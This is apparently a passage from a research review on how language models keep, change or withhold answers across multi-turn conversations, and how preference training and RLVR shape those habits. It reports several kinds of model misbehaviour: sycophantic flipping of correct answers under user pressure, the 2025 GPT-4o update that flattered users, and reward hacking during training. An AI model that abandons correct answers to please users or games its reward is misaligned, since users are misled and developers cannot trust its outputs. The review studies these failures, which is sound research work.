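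To test whether a longer history was responsible, the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B different amounts of the earlier conversation. With more history, the model used more tokens per correct fact, but its factuality score fell only slightly.

The content of the history had a larger effect on accuracy. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen's earlier replies with answers they had written from reliable evidence. Qwen then did better than it had with its own replies or with the question alone. A conversation can therefore improve the final answer if the earlier replies are correct.

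They also did the reverse with GPT-4o, on 85 questions that it had answered well when asked each one alone. They replaced the previous turn with material that was correct but unrelated, wrong and unrelated, or wrong and related to the question. Accuracy fell with each step, and related errors lowered it by far the most. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o had done well and some of that success would have been luck, but this doesn't explain why related errors lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones.

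This is the most direct evidence that wrong content in the conversation history does harm. It supports the idea that a model's guesses can mislead it later, although the researchers inserted these errors and they were not guesses about missing details. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that better earlier replies went with better final ones, though that finding alone could mean only that the model knew some subjects better than others.

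Shortening the history can make replies more efficient as well. When Qwen 2.5 32B summarized the conversation before answering, it used 259 tokens per correct fact, down from 434 without the summary and fewer than the 365 it used when given only the question. Its factuality score also rose by two points, though it contradicted the reference answer slightly more.

### Revising earlier drafts

Removing or summarizing earlier replies is least practical when the user wants the model to revise one of them. *MultiChallenge*, a test from the AI data company Scale, covers revising earlier replies, following earlier instructions, using details the user gave earlier, and staying consistent with previous replies. When the test came out, the best of the leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 41.4%.

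Scores have risen considerably since then. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) rank Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.7% and GPT-5.1 Thinking second with 63.4%. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, since they revised about 54 tasks and replaced the grading model. The results are from March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

Revising earlier drafts was the hardest of the four skills. Models averaged about 38.5% on it, and the best reached 57.5%, while the best score for using details from earlier in the conversation was 82%. The average for revising was lower than every score the top ten models got on the other three skills. Most of the progress had been in following instructions and using earlier details.

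To revise a draft, a model has to keep what is still right and remove what no longer applies. Models fail to do the same thing when their answers grow in a sharded conversation. But the four skills are tested on different tasks, so the revision tasks may be harder. Researchers could test whether the conversation adds to the difficulty by putting the same draft and requested changes into a single message and comparing the scores.

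## Keeping, changing or withholding an answer

A model has to drop whatever no longer applies when it revises a draft, but keep a correct answer when a user doubts it. Being slow to change an answer therefore helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong or out of date. Waiting to answer helps if the model lacks the facts for a good answer, but otherwise wastes the user's time.

### Holding a correct answer

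In their stick-or-switch study, Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and clinical cases in the JAMA journals. The first turn gave the model a choice between the right answer and one wrong option, and later turns added the other wrong options one at a time, with no arguments for them.

Written out for n questions and T turns, with the right answer as the target, the score is:

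C_T = (1/n) × Σ (over questions) Π (over turns 1 to T) [choice = target]

The bracket equals 1 when the model chooses the target at that turn and 0 when it doesn't, so a single switch makes the product 0 for that question. Small risks compound quickly. A model with a 95% chance of choosing the target at each of three turns chooses it at all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). With an 80% chance at each turn, that falls to about 51%.

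On MedQA, the models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options in one message and 41.0% at the end of the conversation, a loss of 16.4 points. They must have lost these points by switching answers, because each model scored higher when choosing between the first two options than with the full list, and would have kept that higher score by keeping its first answer.

The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 distort the average. They all ended at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. Tossing a coin at every turn would give nearly the same scores, 6.25% after four turns (for a question with five options) and 12.5% after three (four options). These models may not have been weighing the options, perhaps because they could not handle the test format. Without them, the average loss on MedQA is about 8 points. GPT-5.2 lost less than one point, GPT-4o lost 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B lost 17.2.

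### Stability under repeated challenges

Guo and colleagues suggested each wrong option once. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged the model for eight rounds, using messages that included "Are you sure?", an insult, a false claim of expertise and one pretending to agree with an answer the model never gave. In one version the user repeated the same message every round, and in the other the user sent the eight messages in random order.

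They used three measures. Follow-up accuracy is the average share of right answers across the rounds. The first sway is the round in which the answer first changes between right and wrong, recorded as round nine if it never does. The position-weighted score adds γ^i for every round i in which the model is right, counting from round 0. Because γ is below one half, a right answer in one round is worth more than right answers in all the later rounds together. With γ at 0.4, a model that is right only in round 0 scores 1, while one that is right only in rounds 1 to 3 scores 0.62.

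Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best first answers, with 85% correct compared with 78% for GPT-4o, but in the follow-up rounds GPT-4o averaged 71% and Claude 63%. On average, GPT-4o first changed its answer at round 6.8 and Claude at round 4.4. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the weakest first answers of the six models, first changed its answer slightly later than Claude but had the lowest follow-up accuracy, at 42%, so a later first change doesn't guarantee more right answers overall.

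He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, worked out where accuracy would settle if the challenges never stopped. Their model has two probabilities: p_TF, the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and p_FT, the chance that a wrong one turns right. If accuracy is now a, the next turn's accuracy is

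a × (1 − p_TF) + (1 − a) × p_FT

and after many turns it approaches

p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT)

If 10% of right answers turn wrong each turn and 5% of wrong answers turn right, accuracy drifts towards 5/15, or 33%, whether it started at 90% or 20%. A model that starts below its long-run accuracy can therefore improve. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and gained about 2 points.

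He and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4.1-nano with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice arithmetic problems. The user said "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. Gemini started with about 41% accuracy and GPT-4.1-nano with 31%, and He and colleagues report that Gemini declined more steeply. Averaged over the three challenges, Gemini's lowest score within ten turns was 9.2 points below its first, compared with 7.6 for GPT-4.1-nano. But relative to their first scores, GPT-4.1-nano lost more, at 25% compared with Gemini's 22%. GPT-4.1-nano also started closer to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it had less room to fall.

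Gemini looks worse by either measure under the long-run formula, with an average projected loss of 12 points compared with 6.6 for GPT-4.1-nano. Some of this result depends on a long extrapolation. Under "Are you sure?", the formula projects a fall in Gemini's accuracy from 41.4% to 25.8%, but its measured accuracy never dropped below 36.4% in ten turns. GPT-4o is more capable than either model and lost less accuracy than both, so higher accuracy does not generally bring a faster decline.

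When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini the same question without challenging its answer, its accuracy changed by less than three points.

### Resisting correction and giving way

Tests that challenge only correct answers give the best score to a model that never changes its answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, also followed up on wrong answers. They gave five models 2,511 solvable arithmetic problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, then asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested that the answer should be 36. The ranges below cover the three follow-ups on the solvable problems.

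| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o, the "know-it-all" of the title, almost never gave up a right answer, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek reconsidered nearly all of its answers. Out of 100 solvable problems, it would get 95 right at first, then give up between 29 and 41 of those answers and correct about three of the other five. When first answers are this accurate, keeping them is the better policy, though it might not be on harder problems. Claude seems to both keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones, but it made only about 50 mistakes on the solvable problems, so its correction rate is uncertain.

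Suggesting 36 had the largest effect on problems the models had no way to solve. Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of the unsolvable problems but kept nearly all its correct answers to the solvable ones. *Not One Belief* separates the effect of the user's disagreement from the effect of the alternative answer the user names, and finds that for short factual answers, the named alternative accounts for almost all of the effect.

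Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, explain how one model can both resist changing its answers and be easily swayed. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85% and 39%.

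Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident in it, although the answer contained no new information. On an easy task, Gemma usually abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it wasn't simply copying. This is direct evidence that having its earlier answer in the assistant history makes a model less likely to change that answer.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds of 4 to 1 are multiplied by 0.3/0.7. It should then be 63% sure and keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, it would fall to about 37%, and Gemma would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. GPT-4o also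 showed both biases.

An argument can make a model abandon a correct answer when bare disagreement doesn't. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) responded to each model's correct answers with a short written argument for a wrong option. Across 2,052 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3.5 35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. Larger Qwen models flipped less often than smaller ones, but Llama 3.3 70B flipped almost twice as often as Qwen3.5 9B, so size predicts little across model families. The length of the argument made no difference on average.

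Telling models that they had written the opposing argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven, by 7.1 points on average. Together with Kumaran and colleagues' result, this suggests that models give extra weight to anything presented as their own words, whichever side it supports.

The most recent study of conversational pressure adds little about current models. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes a test of seven systems, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, that developers have since replaced. The systems were worse at resisting repeated false statements on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Four corrected every error when given a second chance. DeepSeek ranked as most persuadable mainly because it gave sarcastic replies that the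 researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

### Changes the user asks for

A model should adapt when a user changes a requirement, which is different from applying pressure. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a simulated user reveals two details, revises two and switches task twice, ending with a problem from an existing single-turn test. GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% on school arithmetic when the final problem came alone and 80.5% when it came at the end of such a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82%. Both models are much newer than those in the original sharded experiment. Because the conversations mix several kinds of change, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from models still using old details.

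In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test models on conversations in which a user raises a possible change, then either accepts it or drops it. For example, a user buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then switches to two or stays with four. The researchers built 414 such tasks from the sharded problems and ran eight models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

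| What happens during the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Details arrive one at a time | 55.4 |
| The user also asks two clarifying questions | 51.0 |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9 |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4 |

Rejected changes did more damage than accepted ones, so slowness to change is not the main problem. Among the errors that appeared only after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected proposal, while 31% of the new errors after an accepted change contained the old requirement. A model that acts on a rejected proposal is not being conservative in either sense. Chen and colleagues conclude that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force.

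Accuracy fell by 8 points when a change was proposed and then rejected. More than half of that drop also appeared when the user only asked for clarification, so the extra conversation itself causes some of it. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when the researchers put the proposal and its rejection into one complete message, so the confusion can also occur without a conversation.

### Holding an abstention

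Guo and colleagues also tested whether models keep abstaining, by choosing "none of the above", when the right answer is missing, and how often they stop abstaining when the next suggestion is wrong or right. These are the results on MedQA, in percent.

| Model | All options in one message | Right answer held | Abstention held | Switched to a wrong option | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
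| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 34.1 | 52.6 | 17.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 |

GPT-5.2's score barely changed when the model defended an answer but fell 21.0 points when it defended an abstention. The paper's text gives GPT-5.2's losses as 2.3 and 29.5 points directly after the MedQA averages, but those figures come from the JAMA cases.

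The average abstention loss of 32.4 points is harder to interpret than the accuracy loss of 16.4. Guo and colleagues measure both losses from the model's accuracy when the right answer is on the list, but recognizing that no option is right is a different task. Several large models, including Llama 70B, scored at about chance or below on that task even when they saw all the wrong options in one message. Some of the 32.4 points therefore reflects a general reluctance to choose "none of the above", which the conversation didn't cause. The final scores are safer to compare, and they are still 16 points higher for answers than for abstentions.

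The shared starting point also helps explain why larger models seem worse at abstaining. A model with high accuracy can lose more points. GPT-5.2 lost 21.0 points on MedQA and Llama 3.1 8B lost only 4.2, yet GPT-5.2 maintained more abstentions than any other model.

Arithmetic does not fully explain the results for the two Llama models. The 70B version kept fewer abstentions than the 8B version on all three question sets. On MedQA and the JAMA cases, it also abandoned its abstentions far more often, whether the suggested option was right or wrong. A larger model may have enough medical knowledge to find support for almost any diagnosis. If it has already chosen the right answer, it can compare that answer with the new suggestion, but "none of the above" gives it no specific answer to compare. Guo and colleagues suspect instead that preference training has taught models to go along with users,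 but they tested neither explanation.

### Blind switching

Guo and colleagues describe a model as switching blindly if, after abstaining, it adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often. Such a switch gives the user no evidence about whether the suggestion is right. If right and wrong suggestions are equally common, 96% of GPT-5.2's switches on MedQA are to the right answer, compared with about half of Qwen 3 32B's.

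On MedQA, the average model accepted 66% of right suggestions and 36% of wrong ones, so Guo and colleagues' claim that most models tend towards blind switching is too strong there. The claim fits the harder JAMA cases better. GPT-4o accepted 94% of right suggestions on those cases but also 53% of wrong ones, so a switch would be correct only 64% of the time.

Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite weakness. It resisted wrong suggestions on MedQA fairly well, but it also rejected the right answer half the time, which would make it of little use to a patient who has finally named the correct illness.

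### When the question has no answer

Waiting has a clearer benefit when facts are missing. Only 18% to 45% of first replies to Lachenmaier and colleagues' unsolvable problems avoided giving a number. After the follow-ups, DeepSeek's share of appropriate replies rose from 18% to 54%, the best of the five models, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 40%. DeepSeek's readiness to reconsider helped here, although it had made the model lose many right answers on the solvable problems.

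*ICPO* (2026) reports the same pattern that Laban and Hayashi found in conversations where the missing facts arrive later. Every model tested scored higher when it first attempted an answer later in the conversation. Like their results, this doesn't show that waiting caused the higher scores. *ICPO* also finds that models trained with standard RLVR tend to answer incomplete requests overconfidently instead of asking for the missing facts.

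### Cautious wording

A model can hedge and still commit to an answer, so hedging is separate from withholding or changing an answer. Most tests ignore hedging. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that a score based on whether a model keeps or changes its answer doesn't distinguish a model that apologizes while keeping its answer from one that argues back. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does score wording, giving credit for phrases such as "it seems" but none for telling the user "you're completely right".

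The idea that cautious wording protects a model over several turns comes from Munnangi and Savage, who thought GPT-4o's conservative style might explain its smaller loss on patients' questions. None of the studies described here, including theirs, tested it. The only evidence is a set of conflicting correlations.

Lachenmaier and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong answer to an unsolvable problem included a warning that something was off. Claude included one in 70% of cases, GPT-4o in 60% and Phi-4 in 42%. GPT-4o and Phi-4 both mostly kept their mistakes despite this difference, which suggests that models that warn more often aren't much more likely to change their answers. The percentages are rough because the classifier used to detect the warnings was only 75% accurate.

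Other evidence links hedging to changing an answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined where models that answer questions about images begin to abandon a correct answer. Under pressure over several turns, all five models more often began with an expression of doubt such as "I may have been wrong". This expression of doubt is probably the first step of the change rather than its cause. Nikeghbal and colleagues also compared the wording of replies that kept an answer with replies that changed it, and treat the differences only as correlates.

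The closest experiment is in *Firm or Fickle?*, where Li and colleagues added a confidence score, calculated from GPT-4o's word probabilities, to each earlier answer in the conversation. The model's average accuracy under challenge rose from 71.3% to 74.8%, so a record of how sure it was can help it decide when to keep its answer. But the scores came from measured probabilities, which a model's hedges may not match. It is still unknown whether "I think it's three hours" leads to a better conversation than "It's three hours."

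## What preference training rewards

Preference training can teach a model to stop hedging, whether or not hedging helps the conversation. If the reward model gives lower scores to wording like "I think it's three hours", the model will gradually stop using it. Training can discourage short replies and clarifying questions in the same way. Most preference training also scores only a single reply, so the score doesn't reflect how that reply affects the rest of the conversation.

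### Scoring one reply or a whole conversation

In the usual form of RLHF, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues set it out in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), training maximizes the average of

R(x, y) − λ × KL

Here x is the model's input, y is its next reply and R is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model has moved from the version that started this stage, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The input can contain many earlier turns, so adding long conversations to the training data doesn't change the objective. The score still doesn't depend on anything that happens after the next reply.

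*CollabLLM* (2025) defines a conversation-level objective, in which the reward for a reply is the score of the whole conversation, averaged over the ways it might continue after that reply.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, but hasn't yet mentioned that some of them melt. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 10. "Three hours" covers everything in the message and gets 8, while "Do any of them melt?" gets 3. The user then mentions the melting. The model's last reply averages 5 if its first reply was "Three hours", because it corrects itself only some of the time, and 8 if it asked about melting first, because it then gets the answer right.

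| Invented scores | Full guess first | Clarifying question first |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 8 | 3 |
| Last reply | 5 | 8 |
| Both replies added up | 13 | 11 |

The guess scores five points higher than the question on the next reply and three points lower on the last reply. Training on the next reply alone therefore favors the guess, and so does adding the two scores. Covering more turns may change little if the same judge scores each turn separately.

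*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) calculates a reward at the end of a conversation by subtracting a fixed penalty for every turn from the quality of the final answer. If the conversation included five questions, you can't tell from this single number which of them were useful, so the method also scores each question separately, by how much information it draws out and how well the conversation is likely to go afterwards.

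People can also judge whole conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) recommends this because a reply's effect may not be apparent until later.

Training on short-term feedback has caused problems in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is a developer's diagnosis, not a controlled experiment, and the fault was excessive agreement rather than early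 guessing. It still confirms that a major developer trained on ratings of single replies.

### Longer replies

The best evidence that preference training causes a habit comes from comparing a model before and after it, or from changing only the reward. Singhal and colleagues did both for reply length. They trained 7B Llama models with RLHF on three sets of preferences, and average replies grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions (WebGPT), from 203 to 257 on technical questions (Stack) and from 59 to 94 on assistant conversations (RLCD).

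Reward rose too, but much of the rise came from length. When the researchers compared only replies of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A reply gets the full reward of 1 if it hits the target length and less if it is shorter or longer. In simulated judgments, models trained this way beat the original models 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained with ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

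Training for length must have changed the content of the replies as well, because the simulated judges did not favor replies for length alone. The longest of eight replies from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, although it was longer than the trained model's replies. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

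These experiments used small models and early reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested newer reward models and chat models acting as judges. They rewrote replies to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared the models' choices with people's. The models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. Across the five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39% of comparisons. The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

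Some of this probably comes from the training data. In a sample of the human choices used to train the reward models, when only one of the two replies had a list, people picked that reply 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn this tendency into a rule and apply it where lists don't help.

Newer reward models don't all favor length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school arithmetic, using a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of about 480 and a wrong answer of about 180. An older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.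 Preference training may well explain why an older chat model writes long answers, but that explanation can't be assumed for a model trained with one of these newer reward models.

The bias is also hard to remove because people sometimes do want a longer reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people preferred the longer reply. Pressure towards length can also arise without a preference reward model. The same paper describes replies growing longer in training where a language model graded each reply against a list of criteria. About 90% of the weight went to things a reply should contain, and longer replies met more of those criteria.

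### More confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares GPT-3 models from three stages of training. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model used more hedges than expressions of certainty, but the RLHF model did the reverse.

The raters whose choices trained one open reward model had only a slight bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the replies they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. They chose hedged statements 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the raters weren't rewarding them.

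The reward model magnified this difference. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedges. Under the standard formula for converting reward scores into preferences, the 5.9-point gap between plain openings and hedges means a 99.7% chance that a judge prefers the plain one. The exact figure means little, because the researchers scored openings with no answer after them, which the reward model would rarely have seen in training. But the direction matches the raters' choices, and the gap is far larger than theirs.

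A plain statement also comes across as confident. In the same work, people chose whether to rely on an AI system's answers to obscure questions about capital cities. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether preference training causes overconfidence. The researchers compared one pair of models from before and after RLHF and another from before and after DPO, asking each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. In both pairs, the ratings were spread out before preference training and bunched near the top after it. The researchers also attached random confidence ratings to replies and found that reward models gave higher scores to replies with high ratings, even when the replies were bad.

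They then adjusted a reward model to favor high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. A chat model trained with it matched its confidence to its accuracy better than one trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. Only the reward model differed, so the reward must cause at least part of the overconfidence. Reducing the overconfidence did not require a loss of accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on school arithmetic, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.4 points, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

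The problem persists in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same wrong answer with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged from direct answers and removing it. The reward models then preferred direct answers on questions they judged correctly and hedged ones on questions they got wrong.

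Preference training doesn't always discourage caution, however. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 3 7B saved after each stage of training. After DPO, the model made more claims that the evidence supported and also declined to answer more often. The effect on caution presumably depends on which replies the preference data favor.

A model that words its answers more confidently will not necessarily defend them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests how far models agree with an opinion the user has stated. Agreement rose during post-training in all four open model families tested. In OLMo 3.1 32B it rose most sharply at the DPO stage, when the effect of stating an opinion went from 19 to 42 points. Preference training could therefore contribute both to overconfident first answers and to models giving them up too easily. Some recent frontier models resist a leading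 "right?" better, possibly because their developers use a training step that the open models lack.

### Fewer or badly timed questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied three ways people establish that they understand each other: asking what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they said. The researchers took conversations between people seeking emotional support and people providing it, and had models write the supporter's next message at each point. They measured how often the models used each method and how well the timing of these uses matched the human supporter's.

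To find out which stage of training matters, the researchers trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and tested ten saved versions from each stage. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but declined for all three during DPO. In Llama 7B models, agreement was about 40% lower after training on human feedback with either RLHF or DPO.

A likely reason is the Mistral model's preference data, in which only 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

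This is good evidence that preference training made the timing worse, but weaker evidence that it removed clarifying questions. In the published results for Mistral, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages before DPO to 16.0% after, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. Clarifying questions were too rare to show a reliable change. Even the human supporters asked them in only about 3% of their messages.

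Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that the problem arises because raters compare replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. For example, when someone asks an ambiguous question about football, one reply might assume a particular sport while another asks which sport they mean. A rater who sees only these two replies can't tell how useful the user's answer to the clarifying question would be, and may choose the reply that looks complete.

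The researchers instead had simulated users answer the clarifying question and let the model reply again before they labeled which first reply was better. A direct answer won ties, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needless questions. Three small models trained on these labels scored 4% to 5% higher on a measure of correct answers than the same models trained on standard labels. The test used short factual questions and simulated users, but it shows that labeling replies after seeing the next turn can change what a model learns from preference training.

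Studies of finished chat models show how the models behave but not which stage of training caused that behavior. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

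The 2% matches the rate at which people clarified in a separate collection of conversations where they played the assistant. Those people gave more than the user asked for in only 5% of their turns, however, so answering too much is the clearer difference. The comparison is rough because the two collections involved different tasks.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that most models, especially smaller ones, ask too few clarifying questions as a conversation gets longer. But they also tend to keep asking when a user refuses to clarify.

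### Longer training episodes with the same kind of reward

If scoring single replies is part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to have the model hold multi-turn conversations during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). Reward hacking means a model learns to raise its score without giving better replies. The researchers chose counseling and creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

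Qwen3.5 35B was first trained on single counseling replies, with a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. In a separate run on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

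Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties as such habits appear. Every five training steps, another language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favor. A judge then checks all new replies for the habits on the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits found

A reply that would score 3 gets 2 if it shows two of the listed habits. A habit comes off the list once the model stops showing it. With these penalties, the counseling model's final MindEval score was 3.84.

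In the multi-turn version, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score. The reward model now received the model's earlier replies as well, so it might have given a lower score to a fourth message beginning with "Okay". But MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model developed some of the same habits as in single-turn training, including asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice of answers. With the penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

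Longer training episodes alone therefore didn't fix the problem. But this doesn't test every conversation-level objective, because the reward was still an average of separate scores for each reply. In the snowball example, the guess would still score higher under averaging, and the question would score higher only if the reward were based on the final result. Baldo and colleagues also ran the multi-turn test on only one task.

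The researchers also tried to correct the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that favored replies without the habits. MindEval scores still fell late in training, mostly because of different habits.

One habit in this experiment was asking too many questions. Psychologists may well prefer counselors who ask questions, and training could have exaggerated that preference. If so, preference training has no built-in bias against questions, and whether it encourages or discourages them depends on the judges and the task.

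### When a long, direct answer serves the user

Raters often have good reasons for choosing a detailed reply. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence is usually better than a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for detail. But people sometimes choose the shorter or less heavily formatted reply, and *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set drawn from real comparisons in which they did.

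Asking first also has a cost. In the snowball example, suppose an unnecessary extra turn costs the user one point. If nothing melts, "three hours" is correct and the question wastes that point. If the snowballs do melt, asking first improves the last reply from 5 to 8. With probability p that a detail is missing, asking is better when

3 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 25%. With these invented numbers, a model should answer immediately if it is at least 75% sure that the request is complete. This supports the view that an early guess can be a reasonable choice, as Liu and colleagues argued in their work on intent mismatch.

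*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) includes such drawbacks in its test and finds that accurate models don't always judge well when to ask and when to stop. Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve this. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues did so with GPT-3.5, follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, above the human supporters' 28%, but their timing barely improved.

Whether hedges help also depends on where they appear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to replies they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of those replies fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct replies barely changed. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, about a third fell on correct replies, and the hedges had no significant effect on acceptance.

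A model can sometimes give an answer and ask a question at the same time. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version developed to ask for more information. Participants rated the second version as more helpful and more relevant to them. Its interface showed the best answer so far in a separate column, so participants didn't have to wait for one. Ten people interviewed in an earlier study valued the questions even when the answer came several turns later.

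User satisfaction can be a misleading reward even when measured over a whole conversation. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant. When the assistant asked clarifying questions, people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

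## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, so a wrong reply can't earn a reward by pleasing a judge. The usual rule, given in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), is a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, though some developers use −1 instead of 0. Under either rule, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct (*F-GRPO*, 2026).

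### Why asking and revising earn nothing

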